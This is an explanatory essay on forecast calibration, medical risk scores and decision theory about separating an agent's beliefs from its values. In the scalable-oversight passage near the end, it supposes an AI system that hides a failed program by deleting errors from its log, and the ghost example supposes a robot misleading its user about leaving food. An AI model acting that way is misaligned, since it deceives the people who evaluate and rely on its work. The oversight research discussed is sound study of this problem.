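The usual way to check calibration is a reliability diagram. An analyst sorts forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%, and plots how often the event happened in each bin against the average forecast. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

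ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) · |observed frequencyₘ − average forecastₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of forecasts in bin m and n is the total. Maximum calibration error takes the largest gap instead of the average.

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues used these measures to show that the image classifiers of the time were more accurate than older ones but worse calibrated. One 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce its training loss further only by becoming more confident. In one training run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse. This helps a user for whom all errors are equally bad, but it can hurt anyone whose threshold depends on accurate probabilities.

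Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides the scores from which the network computes its probabilities by a single number T, chosen on held-out data. With two possible outcomes, T = 2 replaces the odds with their square root, so odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1. The most likely class stays the same. The adjustment cut the 110-layer network's ECE to 1.3%.

A low ECE does not guarantee good decisions, because ECE weights all errors equally, whether or not they change a decision. The table shows three predictors used with the alarm's costs. Their forecasts are correct except for the errors listed.

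| Errors | ECE with 15 equal bins | Extra cost per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reports 0.60 when the risk is 0.80, in half of cases | 0.10 | 0 |
| Reports 0.03 when the risk is 0.08, in 5% of cases | 0.0025 | 300 |
| Reports 0.03 when the risk is 0.08 in half of cases, and 0.06 when it is 0.01 in the other half | 0 | 7,000 |

The predictor with the highest expected calibration error (ECE) makes no wrong decisions, while the one with an ECE of zero gets every decision wrong. Its ECE is zero because its lowest bin, which runs from 0 to 6.7%, includes the decision threshold, and the errors on either side of the threshold cancel out.

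*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which examines the calibration of language models used as judges, warns that ECE with fixed bins can be substantially biased and depends on the choice of bins. The paper relies mainly on measures such as the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. The Brier score would detect the cancelling errors, but it would still rank the harmless predictor as the worst of the three. A small calibration error, measured without bins, limits how much any user can lose, in proportion to what the user has at stake. But this error is as hard to estimate from data as the gain from adjusting forecasts that Gopalan and colleagues studied. Decision calibration avoids some of these problems by checking forecasts separately for each action they lead to.

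### When the data change

A model's calibration depends on the cases it is used on, so a calibrated model can become miscalibrated when those cases change. Suppose a model is calibrated in a screening programme where 2% of people have a disease, and a clinic adopts it for patients of whom 5.4% have the disease. The clinic leaves the model unchanged and assigns the same harm to each kind of mistake. Even if the disease produces the same symptoms in both places, the model now understates every patient's odds of having it by a factor of 2.8, the same error as in the alarm example.

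Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested this kind of failure on a large scale. They trained image classifiers on ordinary pictures and tested them on pictures with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE on undistorted pictures, but the ECE rose sharply as the distortion increased. It rose less when they averaged the predictions of several separately trained networks, and five networks gave most of the benefit. In a simpler test, they gave non-digit images to classifiers trained on handwritten digits, and most methods still made confident predictions.

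*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that the problem remains in models that classify geospatial images. When cloud was added to the images, temperature scaling barely changed one model's expected calibration error, from 0.400 to 0.403. The engineers had chosen the temperature using clear images, so it didn't account for cloud. A final layer based on a Gaussian process roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud, with similar accuracy.

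An engineer who knows how the cases have changed can correct for the change. The clinic could multiply the model's odds by 2.8 if it knew that only the prevalence had changed. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* describes a similar correction, which gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. This correction requires that the link between inputs and outcomes stay the same and that the old data cover the new cases. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a language model to state its confidence both before and after it reasons about a question. The training improved calibration on two sets of questions unlike the training data, though clear errors remained.

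### Net benefit

Medical researchers measure the harm from miscalibration with net benefit, which builds the decision threshold t into the score:

NB(t) = TP/n − (FP/n) · t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of patients with the disease whom the model selects for treatment, FP is the number without the disease whom it selects, and n is the total number of patients. The factor t/(1 − t) is the harm of treating a healthy patient relative to the benefit of treating a sick one, which is 1/19 when the threshold t is 0.05. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero. Treating everybody has a net benefit of π − (1 − π) · t/(1 − t), where π is the proportion of patients with the disease. A model that has a lower net benefit than either of these is worse than having no model.

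Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of Risk Prediction Models*, simulated 500,000 patients at a time and distorted accurate risk estimates without changing how the model ranked patients. Miscalibration always lowered net benefit. Understated risks could make a model worse than treating everyone when the treatment threshold was below the disease rate, and overstated risks could make it worse than treating no one when the threshold was above that rate. Risk estimates that were too close to the average never made a model worse than either default.

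*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) explains these failures with two exact conditions. A model beats treating no one if the disease rate among the patients it selects is above the threshold. It beats treating everyone if the rate among the patients it leaves out is below the threshold.

*Explainable machine learning and multivariable logistic regression* took a model developed to detect chronic lung disease in community screening and tested it on 650 patients in a Chinese clinical cohort. Of these patients, 111 had the disease, 2.76 times as many as the model predicted. At the screening threshold of 9.81%, the model flagged 41 of the patients with the disease and 64 of those without it.

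| Strategy | Sick patients flagged | Healthy patients flagged | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the model | 41 | 64 | 0.052 |
| Flag everyone | 111 | 539 | 0.081 |
| Flag no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 545 patients the model cleared, 70 (12.8%) had the disease. That rate is above the threshold, so by Hoessly's condition flagging everyone had to be better than using the model. The threshold corresponds to a missed case being about nine times as bad as a false alarm. Because the model understated the odds of disease roughly threefold, using it with that threshold amounted to counting a missed case as only about three times as bad.

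Van Calster and Vickers also describe a case of the opposite error. After chemotherapy for testicular cancer, surgeons often remove lymph nodes that may still contain tumour, but this does not help if the tissue is benign. A model built from 150 patients in Norway to predict benign tissue gave probabilities that were too extreme for 315 patients in Indiana. For surgeons who would leave the tissue in place only if the probability that it was benign met a threshold between 65% and 90%, using the model was worse than operating on everyone. Recalibrating the model removed the harm without adding medical information.

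### Heart disease and statins

American doctors have used miscalibrated probabilities in routine care. From 2013, guidelines recommended statins, which lower cholesterol, for people whose ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke was at least 7.5% according to formulas called the Pooled Cohort Equations. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021) note in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* that this threshold implies that the benefit of a statin to someone who would otherwise have a heart attack or stroke is about 12 times its harm to someone who would not.

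The old equations overstated the risk. *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* (Murphy, Hershey and colleagues, 2026) compared them with the newer PREVENT equations in 6,098 people followed for a median of ten years. Across the risk categories, only 50% to 64% of the events the old equations predicted happened. The new equations were much better calibrated, although they ranked people by risk no better. If the old error was about the same near the threshold, a reported risk of 7.5% meant a true risk of 4% to 5%. In that case, doctors who followed the guideline were acting as though the benefit were 20 to 26 times the harm, about twice the stated ratio.

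Correcting the probabilities alone would have changed treatment substantially. *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines* (Spitz, Metlock and colleagues, 2026) cites a projection that using the new equations with the old threshold would make 14.3 million fewer Americans eligible for statins. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup* found that eligibility would fall by 78% in one group of clinic patients not already taking statins.

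The 2026 guideline adopted the new equations but also lowered the threshold to 5%, which implies a ratio of 19. With both changes, the share of people in Murphy and colleagues' sample who were advised to take statins fell only from 55% to 50%. The lower threshold brought the guideline's stated values closer to the ones doctors had unknowingly been applying. Spitz and colleagues found that eligibility rose nationally, from 40% to 54% of adults aged 30 to 79, because the guideline also added grounds for treatment such as kidney disease and 30-year risk.

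*PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* found that the new equations understated the risk for people not taking statins, an error that doesn't show up in the overall averages. The old equations came closer for most of this group. These are the people for whom a doctor has to decide whether to start treatment. Statins prevent some heart attacks, so an equation can be accurate for a population that includes many statin users and still underestimate the risk for someone who would go untreated.

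### Language models choosing contracts

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether overconfidence leads language models to take on work they cannot do. The researchers offered each model nine contracts, one at a time, to write short Python programs. A correct program earned $1, an incorrect one lost $1, and declining cost nothing. For each contract, the model could see its earlier results, stated its probability of success, and then accepted or declined. The researchers chose the tasks so that a model could solve half of them on average. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while a model that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

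Every model remained overconfident, even after repeated failures. GPT 4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts and made more money, although it became no better at telling which tasks it could do.

To test whether the choices made sense given the stated probabilities, Barkan and colleagues grouped them by how much the model had earned so far. Within each group, they looked for the stated probability that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. This threshold correctly predicted most of the decisions. They then used the thresholds to work out each model's utility function. At its threshold p, a model with earnings w should be indifferent between accepting and declining:

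p · u(w + 1) + (1 − p) · u(w − 1) = u(w)

For example, suppose a model with no earnings has a threshold of 0.7. If u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, then u(−1) = −2.33, so losing a dollar matters 2.33 times as much as gaining one. Every model tested was risk-averse, and its utility rose with earnings. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the choices were approximately rational given the stated probabilities, and that the poor results came mainly from overconfidence.

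The evidence for risk aversion is weaker because of the equivalence between odds and costs. A model that overstates its odds of success by a factor of 2.33 and accepts at a stated probability of 0.7 takes the same contracts as an accurate, risk-neutral model. The high thresholds could partly reflect an allowance for overconfidence that the stated probabilities leave out. They could also be higher because the instructions told the models to decline any contract they were not confident about. Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that stated confidence may differ from whatever guides a model's decisions, but found that stated confidence predicted those decisions well.

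The study covered models released up to late 2025. In a separate test on single tasks, more capable Claude models were less overconfident, while the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

### Padding the costs

If an alarm understates the odds by a factor of 2.8, an engineer might leave the probabilities alone and multiply the penalty for a miss by 2.8, from 19 to 53. This lowers the threshold to about 0.018, so the alarm rings when it reports a probability of 0.03. For a single decision with fixed penalties, this can work as well as correcting the probabilities. Mishra and colleagues show that moving the cutoff on the original risk score can achieve any gain that recalibrating the score would.

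The repair fails when the calibration error changes. If someone retrains the alarm so that its probabilities are accurate but leaves the loss of 53 in the file, some of its decisions get worse. At a true risk of 0.03, the alarm now rings, with an expected loss of 0.97, when silence would have an expected loss of 0.57.

Moving a model to another hospital can reverse the direction of its error. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* tested a model that predicts which thyroid cancers will stop responding to radioactive iodine. In the original test set, the average predicted risk was 7.3%, but 15.6% of patients had the outcome. At another centre, the average predicted risk was 24.1%, but only 14.8% had it. A safety margin added to offset the understated risk in the first group would have made the overstatement in the second more harmful.

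Even when the error is stable, one multiplier may not correct every decision. Suppose a cancer model is overconfident, so that the true odds are the square root of the reported odds. A doctor orders another test when the risk is above 5% and operates when it is above 75%. An engineer would have to multiply the weight given to a missed cancer by 19 to correct the testing decisions, and the weight given to a needless operation by 3 to correct the surgery decisions. Temperature scaling with T = 2 would correct both without changing the doctor's weights.

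Padding also makes the cost file misleading. An inspector who finds a cost of 53 cannot tell how much of it reflects the harm of a fire and how much compensates for a bad sensor.

Mishra and colleagues instead recalibrate the probabilities, giving extra weight to patients whose risk is near the treatment threshold. They prove that a risk score has the highest net benefit among all its recalibrated versions exactly when it is accurate at that threshold. The doctor's values determine where accuracy matters most, but the result is still a risk estimate that can be checked against outcomes. Concentrating on the threshold leaves less data to work with, so the estimate becomes less precise. A clinic with different patients also still needs its own outcome data to check whether the correction holds there.

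## Can beliefs and values be told apart by watching what an agent chooses?

An inspector who has only a log of when a fire alarm rang cannot separate the alarm's probabilities from its utilities. A person makes many more kinds of choice, and an observer can offer her bets designed to reveal her beliefs. In 1954 Leonard Savage proved that a rich enough set of choices yields both an agent's probabilities and its utilities. His theorem is the best reason to think that an observer can tell the two apart, but the probabilities are unique only under an assumption that the observer cannot test by watching the choices.

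### Savage's theorem

Suppose an observer wants to know how likely a woman thinks it is to rain tomorrow. He lets her choose between a ticket that pays $100 if it rains and one that pays $100 if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. If she is indifferent when 60 of the balls are red, her probability of rain seems to be 0.6. He doesn't need to know how much she wants $100, as long as she wants it.

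Savage's method works without an urn of known contents. In his theory, an act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world, and the agent ranks all such acts. His postulates restrict the ranking. One requires that an agent that prefers one outcome to another still prefers it when considering only the states in which some event happens, unless the agent doesn't care which outcome it gets in those states. Another requires that an agent that would rather bet on rain than on snow for a $100 prize would also rather bet on rain for a $10 prize.

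If the ranking satisfies all the postulates, there are probabilities P and utilities U such that the agent prefers act f to act g exactly when

Σₛ P(s) · U(f(s)) > Σₛ P(s) · U(g(s))

In the usual statement of Savage's theorem, only one probability function P fits the agent's choices, and the utility function U is fixed apart from its unit and zero point. Savage's own proof needs infinitely many states, but Baccelli (2021) notes in *Expected Utility in 3D* that close variants cover a finite number.

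In this formula U depends on the outcome but not on the state, so $100 is worth the same whether or not it rains. Suppose instead that the woman needs a taxi when it rains, so money is worth 1.5 times as much to her on a wet day. If her probability of rain is 0.5, the rain ticket is worth 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. The urn ticket is worth 0.6 times the average value of the money over wet and dry days, or 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.75. She is again indifferent at 60 red balls, and the observer wrongly concludes that her probability of rain is 0.6.

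### The man whose wife is ill

The best-known example of this problem comes from a letter the economist Robert Aumann wrote to Savage, published as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). A man's wife is gravely ill and needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. An observer offers the man bets on the result to try to find out how likely he thinks she is to survive.

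In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) supposes that the man is a surgeon, so his wife has a practical reason to want his opinion. Baccelli then considers four ways the man might react to her death. In each, x dollars are worth x to him if she survives.

| His reaction if she dies | Value of x dollars if she dies | His probability that she dies | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| He becomes cautious | √x | 1/2 | The likelihoods depend on the size of the prize |
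| He becomes an ascetic | −x | 1/3 | Her death is less likely than an impossible event |
| He stops caring about money | The same for every x | 1/2 | Her death has probability 0 |
| He enjoys money half as much | x/2 | 1/2 | Her death has probability 1/3 |

Suppose an event has probability 1/10 and can happen only if the cautious husband's wife survives. For a prize of $100, a bet on this event is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 to him, and a bet on her death is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5. For a prize of $9, the values are 0.9 and 1.5. He therefore seems to change his mind about which event is more likely, although only the prize has changed. This violates one of Savage's postulates, as does the ascetic's behaviour, so the observer can at least tell that something is wrong.

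The other two husbands satisfy every postulate. Suppose the man thinks his wife has a 1 in 2 chance of surviving, and money would be worth half as much to him if she died. A bet on her survival is then worth twice as much to him as the same bet on her death. He would make the same choices if he valued money equally in both cases and thought her chance of survival was 2 in 3. An observer using Savage's method would therefore wrongly conclude that he puts her chance at 2 in 3.

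Savage replied that Aumann had described the outcomes incompletely. The man receives either "$50 and the operation has failed" or "$50 and the operation has succeeded", and he can value these differently without his utility depending on the state. Baccelli objects that the man must then rank impossible acts, such as one that gives him $50 and a successful operation even in the states where the operation fails. The new description also rules out state-dependent utility by definition, although insurance economists routinely assume that the value of money depends on a person's health.

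Impossible acts are a problem for ordinary decisions too. In *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, Gaifman and Liu give the example of a traveller whose flight may be cancelled. Savage's proof assumes that every outcome has a constant act, which produces that outcome in every state. The traveller therefore has to consider an act that gets her there by plane, or gives her something equally good, even if the flight is cancelled. Gaifman and Liu prove that two constant acts, one better than the other, are enough to assign utilities when each act has finitely many possible outcomes. The agent then has to imagine far fewer impossible acts, but the theory still assumes that an outcome's utility is the same in every state where it occurs.

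### Dollars and yen

Even a careful observer may not know which outcomes an agent values equally in every state of the world. In 1990, Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane gave an example in which the probabilities an observer infers depend on which currency the observer assumes has constant value. An agent does not know whether tomorrow's exchange rate will be 100, 125 or 150 yen to the dollar. Three tickets each pay $1 at a different one of these rates and nothing at the other two, and the agent is indifferent between them. Suppose that its utility is proportional to the money it receives.

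If a dollar is worth the same to the agent at every rate, the three rates must be equally likely. But the same tickets pay 100, 125 and 150 yen. If a yen is worth the same at every rate, indifference requires

100 · P₁ = 125 · P₂ = 150 · P₃

The probabilities are then in the ratio 15 to 12 to 10, and they must add up to one.

| Rate (yen per dollar) | Probability if dollars have constant value | Probability if yen have constant value |
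|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1/3 | 15/37 |
| 125 | 1/3 | 12/37 |
| 150 | 1/3 | 10/37 |

The agent would make the same choices on either account. If it values yen equally at every rate, a dollar is worth 1.5 times as much to it at the highest rate as at the lowest. An observer who measures payoffs in dollars will therefore say that the agent's utilities depend on the state, while one who measures them in yen will say that they don't.

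The method works for any agent that satisfies Savage's postulates. Let P and U be the probabilities and utilities that Savage's method produces, and let P* be any other probabilities that are positive in the same states. Give each outcome x a new utility in each state s:

U*(x, s) = U(x) · P(s)/P*(s)

Multiplying by P*(s) cancels the denominator, so for every act f

Σₛ P*(s) · U*(f(s), s) = Σₛ P(s) · U(f(s))

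Every act keeps its expected utility, so the agent's ranking of acts is unchanged. In the currency example, P(s)/P*(s) equals 37/45, 37/36 and 37/30, which are in the ratio 4 to 5 to 6, the same as the three exchange rates.

As Baccelli points out, an observer could use this method to give the same probabilities to every agent that satisfies Savage's postulates, however differently those agents behave. The observer also can't tell an agent that gives a state zero probability from one that thinks the state possible but finds all outcomes in it equally good, like the husband who stops caring about money, because both make the same choices. The observer can firmly conclude only that the agent gives a nonzero probability to any state in which it cares what happens.

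The choices show much more about the agent's values. The new utilities multiply everything in a given state by the same positive number, so within that state they don't change the order of the outcomes, the relative sizes of the gaps between them or the agent's attitude to risk. The observer can't tell how much outcomes in one state matter compared with outcomes in another. This doesn't matter for predicting the agent's choices, which requires only the product of probability and utility, but the surgeon's wife needs the probability itself.

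Watching the agent learn does not help either. Suppose it finds out that the rate will not be 150. The probabilities of the two remaining rates become 1/2 and 1/2 if we assume a dollar has the same value to the agent at every rate, and 5/9 and 4/9 if we assume a yen does. Under the second assumption, the lower rate is more probable by 5 to 4, but a dollar at that rate is worth only 4/5 as much as at the higher rate, so the two assumptions still predict the same choices.

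### The Jeffrey–Bolker framework

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a theory in which the agent ranks propositions, such as "I have a refreshing swim with friends", without separating states from outcomes. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains that a swimmer might or might not get cramp, and a swimmer with cramp might or might not drown. How much a person wants the swim therefore depends on how likely she thinks cramp and drowning are. In Bolker's version, every proposition can be divided further in this way, so none has a value independent of the agent's beliefs.

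Let P(A) be the probability of proposition A and V(A) its utility. If A and B cannot both be true, then

V(A or B) = [P(A) · V(A) + P(B) · V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Savage's agent has to rank gambles that attach any outcome to any state, such as one in which a coin toss determines tomorrow's weather. Jeffrey's agent never has to consider such a gamble, because propositions keep the probabilities that the agent actually gives them. Broome reports that Jeffrey considered this the theory's main advantage. But it leaves the observer with fewer preferences to work from, and they do not fix the probabilities. Bolker proved that P′ and V′ represent the same preferences as P and V exactly when

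P′ = P · (cV + d)

V′ = (aV + b)/(cV + d)

for numbers a, b, c and d that meet three conditions:

- ad − bc is positive
- cV + d is positive for every proposition in the ranking
- cV + d equals 1 for the proposition that is certain to be true

The last two conditions make P′ a probability function. Because ad − bc is positive, V′ rises whenever V rises, so the propositions stay in the same order. The averaging rule also still holds. P and P · V both add up when two exclusive propositions are combined, and P′ and P′ · V′ are weighted sums of them, so they add up too.

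Suppose a good state and a bad state each have probability 0.5, and their utilities are 1 and −1. Let a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1. The table also includes a proposition that is true in the bad state and in half of the good state.

| Proposition | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good state | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Bad state | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |
| Bad state or half of the good state | 0.75 | −0.33 | 0.625 | −0.4 |
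| Either state | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the original description, the agent considers the two states equally likely, and one is as good as the other is bad. In the new description, it thinks it is more likely to be in the good state but has more to lose in the bad one. The agent ranks all four propositions in the same order under both descriptions.

This freedom is narrower than in the currency example, where any probabilities would do. Here the change in a proposition's probability depends only on its utility, so two equally good propositions keep their relative probabilities. Extreme possibilities narrow the freedom further. If each state contained unlikely possibilities with utilities close to 10 and −10, c could not go beyond 0.1 in either direction, and the probability of the good state would have to stay between 0.45 and 0.55. If the utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, c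 must be zero and the probabilities are unique. Broome says it is unclear what is special about preferences of this kind, so an observer would struggle to recognise them.

### Is probability a form of preference?

Some writers conclude that there is no further fact about which probabilities are the agent's real ones. Wei Dai suggested in 2009 that the probability of a possible world might measure how much the agent cares about it. Vladimir Nesov observed in the same year that probability and utility can be interchanged without changing the preferences. Abram Demski later drew each proposition as an arrow, with P as its horizontal coordinate and P · V as its vertical one, so that Bolker's transformation is a change of axes. If the preferences consist only of the arrows and their order, how to divide them into beliefs and values is a matter of convention.

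The argument depends on the premise that an agent's state of mind consists only of preferences. A realist about belief can accept all the mathematics and reject that premise. The surgeon formed his opinion about the operation from his medical knowledge, and his fondness for his wife is not part of his evidence. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek made a similar point in 2007 with an imaginary monk who has no preferences but still thinks some things more likely than others. The physicist E. T. Jaynes built his account of probability on rules for consistent reasoning, without using preferences.

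The realist has the stronger argument when we can examine something besides choices. For the fire alarm, that means its belief and cost files. For a person, it includes what she has seen, what she was taught and what she says. This evidence does not help an observer who is committed to using only choices. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) quotes Robert Nau's conclusion that true probability makes sense only as a basic concept, which people reveal through "unsubstantiated verbal reports".

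### Evidence beyond ordinary bets

Paying the surgeon for accuracy, the obvious way to make his verbal report more trustworthy, brings back the error that his bets contained. Suppose he reports a probability r that his wife will survive, and receives 1 − (1 − r)² if she does and 1 − r² if she does not. Someone who values money equally in both cases does best by reporting honestly. But if the surgeon would enjoy money half as much after her death, and his real probability is 1/2, his best report is 2/3. Paying him nothing removes this distortion, but it also removes any reward for thinking carefully or telling the truth.

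Edi Karni and David Schmeidler proposed a different kind of question. Baccelli describes their method in three steps, which work as follows for the same husband:

1. The observer offers real bets and finds that a dollar if the wife survives counts for twice as much as a dollar if she dies. This is the combined effect of belief and value.
2. He asks the man to compare imaginary lotteries that state the chance of survival. At stated odds of one to one, the man is indifferent between $10 if she survives and $20 if she dies. His own beliefs play no part here, so a dollar is worth twice as much to him if she survives.
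3. He divides the first ratio by the second and gets 1, so the man considers survival and death equally likely.

This also helps with the husband who would stop caring about money. The observer can learn that his lack of interest comes from his values, not from certainty that his wife will live, but the method still can't recover the probability he assigns to her death.

Baccelli's main reservation is that the answers are not choices. A comparison at stated odds shows at best what the man would choose if he had different beliefs. The theorem also needs comparisons between lotteries with different chances of survival, and nobody ever chooses which beliefs to have. The method therefore identifies beliefs by giving up the rule that only choices count as evidence.

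Agents who can influence events provide more evidence, because their efforts show which states they want. But their influence also complicates the bets. An archer offered $100 for missing a target may miss on purpose, so an observer learns little about his confidence in his aim. Baccelli argues that choices can reveal beliefs even when the agent has no such influence, contrary to what he says most specialists had come to think. He also argues that beliefs can be easier to infer from choices when agents depart from expected utility.

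An observer can sometimes tell beliefs from values by watching a maxmin agent, which judges each act by the worst probability in a set. Suppose the agent's probability of rain ranges from 0.3 to 0.5, and the observer tries to redescribe it by halving its utilities when it rains and doubling the weight on rain to compensate. The weights on rain and no rain change from 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.6 and 0.7, which add up to 1.3, and from 0.5 and 0.5 to 1 and 0.5, which add up to 1.5. Dividing by a single number can't turn both pairs into probabilities, so this usual way of redescribing an agent fails. The observer must still know that the agent follows the maxmin rule.

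### Learning a person's values from behaviour

All of these methods assume that the agent chooses consistently. Real people forget things, act on impulse and misjudge risks, which makes it harder to work out what they want. Engineers face this problem when they try to build machines that learn a person's values by observing her, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) analyse this question in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner includes her beliefs, biases and habits. The observer sees only her policy π, the rule that gives her action in each situation, and looks for pairs (p, R) that satisfy p(R) = π.

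Suppose a woman buys a lottery ticket every Friday. Several pairs explain this equally well.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Rational, with accurate beliefs | She enjoys playing |
| Rational, except that she overestimates her chance of winning | She wants money |
| Always does the opposite of what would serve her goals | She wants to avoid buying tickets |
| Buys a ticket every Friday, whatever she wants | Anything at all |

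The last planner ignores the reward function and returns the observed policy. Such a planner exists for any policy, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

Scientists normally prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and show that preferring simpler pairs does not solve the problem. Given the true pair, a short extra program can run the true planner on the true reward to obtain the policy. Another short program can turn that policy into a planner that always returns it, with a reward of zero for everything, or into a perfectly rational planner, with a reward for doing exactly what the policy prescribes. These degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the true one, and may well be simpler, because they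 don't need to contain any information about how to separate the person's values from her mistakes.

A planner that maximises R also behaves exactly like one that minimises −R, and the second description takes only a few more symbols. An observer can predict the woman's purchases with any of these pairs, but a machine designed to help her needs the correct one. It might remind her to buy a ticket if she enjoys the lottery, but it should tell her the odds if she wants money and overestimates her chances.

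The result shows that the observer needs assumptions about how people think, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, and that observing more behaviour cannot supply them. It does not show that all the pairs are equally plausible. People make normative assumptions about each other all the time. Someone who sees a man search an empty drawer for his keys assumes he wants the keys and is mistaken about where they are, not that he enjoys looking in drawers.

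### Modelling what the person believes

Lang and Forré (2025) make part of the planner explicit in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They consider people who evaluate an AI system's work without fully understanding what the system did. A learning program that treats their scores as accurate will learn to reward work that only looks good. Lang and Forré propose that the program also model what the evaluators believed when they scored the work.

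For example, an evaluator sees only the log of a program that an AI system wrote. When the log is clean, she thinks there is a 90% chance that the program works, and gives it 8 points. When the log contains errors, she thinks the chance is 20%, and gives it 1 point. If her scores are expected values, and w and f are the values of a working and a failed program, then

0.9w + 0.1f = 8

0.2w + 0.8f = 1

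The solution is w = 9 and f = −1. If the AI system produces a failed program and deletes the errors from the log, the evaluator gives it 8 points, but the learning program can calculate that this outcome is worth −1 to her.

The calculation fails if her beliefs do not vary enough. If she thought the chance of success was 50% whatever the log contained, both scores would depend only on the sum w + f, and no number of evaluations would separate w from f. The calculation also depends on a correct model of her beliefs. A learner that assumed she was only 60% confident after a clean log would infer that w = 15 and f = −2.5.

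Nobody is likely to know an evaluator's beliefs this precisely, so Lang and Forré look for a weaker requirement. They show that the learner can use a broader model, as long as that model can represent the evaluator's actual beliefs and values and her feedback resolves the remaining ambiguity. They tentatively suggest taking such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model adapted to imitate the evaluator. The learner would then rely on an assumption about how faithfully the AI model represents her beliefs, instead of an assumption about what they are.

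### Recovering beliefs when the values are known

Conversely, an observer who knows an agent's utility function can sometimes use its choices to reconstruct a causal model of its environment. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt prove this for agents that keep making good decisions when their environment changes in many different ways, provided the observer can find out what the agent would do after each change. The model is exact if the agent always chooses optimally. If the agent falls slightly short, the possible error grows with the shortfall. The proof covers decisions that do not alter the environment, and it requires that no single action is best in every case.

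The reconstruction relies on finding the point at which the agent's choice changes. Suppose an observer knows that a walker takes an umbrella when her chance of getting wet is above 50%. He installs sprinklers over her path and tells her the probability q that they will be on, whether or not it rains. If her probability of rain is p, her chance of getting wet is p + q · (1 − p). If she starts taking the umbrella when q reaches 0.2, p must be 0.375. An observer who wrongly assumed a threshold of two thirds would infer a probability of 0.58 from the same behaviour.

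*General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method for agents that can pursue many goals over many steps. The observer lets the agent choose between two goals, such as making an action succeed at most k times in 100 attempts or making it succeed more than k times. If the agent switches goals when k is about 30, it is acting as though the action succeeds about 30% of the time. Here the observer sets the goals and so knows what the agent wants.

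With enough control over the environment, he may not need to know the walker's threshold in advance. He could put a roof over the path, so that only the sprinklers can wet her, and raise their announced probability until she takes the umbrella. He would then know her threshold without relying on her beliefs about rain, and could remove the roof and measure her probability of rain as before. This method replaces Karni and Schmeidler's imaginary lotteries with real choices, which is possible for sprinklers but not for the surgeon's wife. It also requires the walker to believe the announced probabilities and to mind sprinkler water exactly as much as rain.

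## What if values refer to things that exist only in the agent's model?

The observer with the sprinklers can measure the walker's threshold because both of them know what it means to get wet. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, so somebody has to describe those outcomes in terms the agent can connect to the world. This is easy for a thermostat, which only needs a temperature reading. People care about their friends, their health and forests, but they don't sense any of these directly. A person infers them from what she sees and hears. They are latent variables in her model of the world, so her values are defined in terms that come from her beliefs.

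### The pointers problem

Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that if values refer to things in a person's model, it is hard even to say what a machine should learn when it learns those values. People want things to be true, not just to believe they are. A woman whose friend went missing ten years ago may hope that he is living happily, although she will never find out. But the variables her hope refers to belong to her model, and another model may contain nothing that matches them. The pointers problem is the task of finding what these variables correspond to.

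His example of a variable with no match is the happiness of ghosts. Suppose a woman wants her grandfather's ghost to be at peace, which is worth 10 to her. She thinks the chance of this is 90% if someone leaves food at his grave and 20% if nobody does. Leaving the food herself lowers her utility by 3. The expected utility is 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6 if she leaves it and 0.2 × 10 = 2 if she doesn't, so she leaves it. She then asks a robot to take over. The robot's model contains no ghosts, and it predicts everything she can observe more accurately than her model does.

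If the robot plans with her model, it leaves the food. If it plans with its own model and drops the ghost, only the cost of 3 remains, so it stops. If it maximises her estimate of how the ghost is doing, it should tell her that the food is there and save the money, which she would value at 9. It might also decide that she really wants to honour her grandfather's memory, but her utility function assigns no value to that. Her values and the robot's beliefs don't determine which of these is right.

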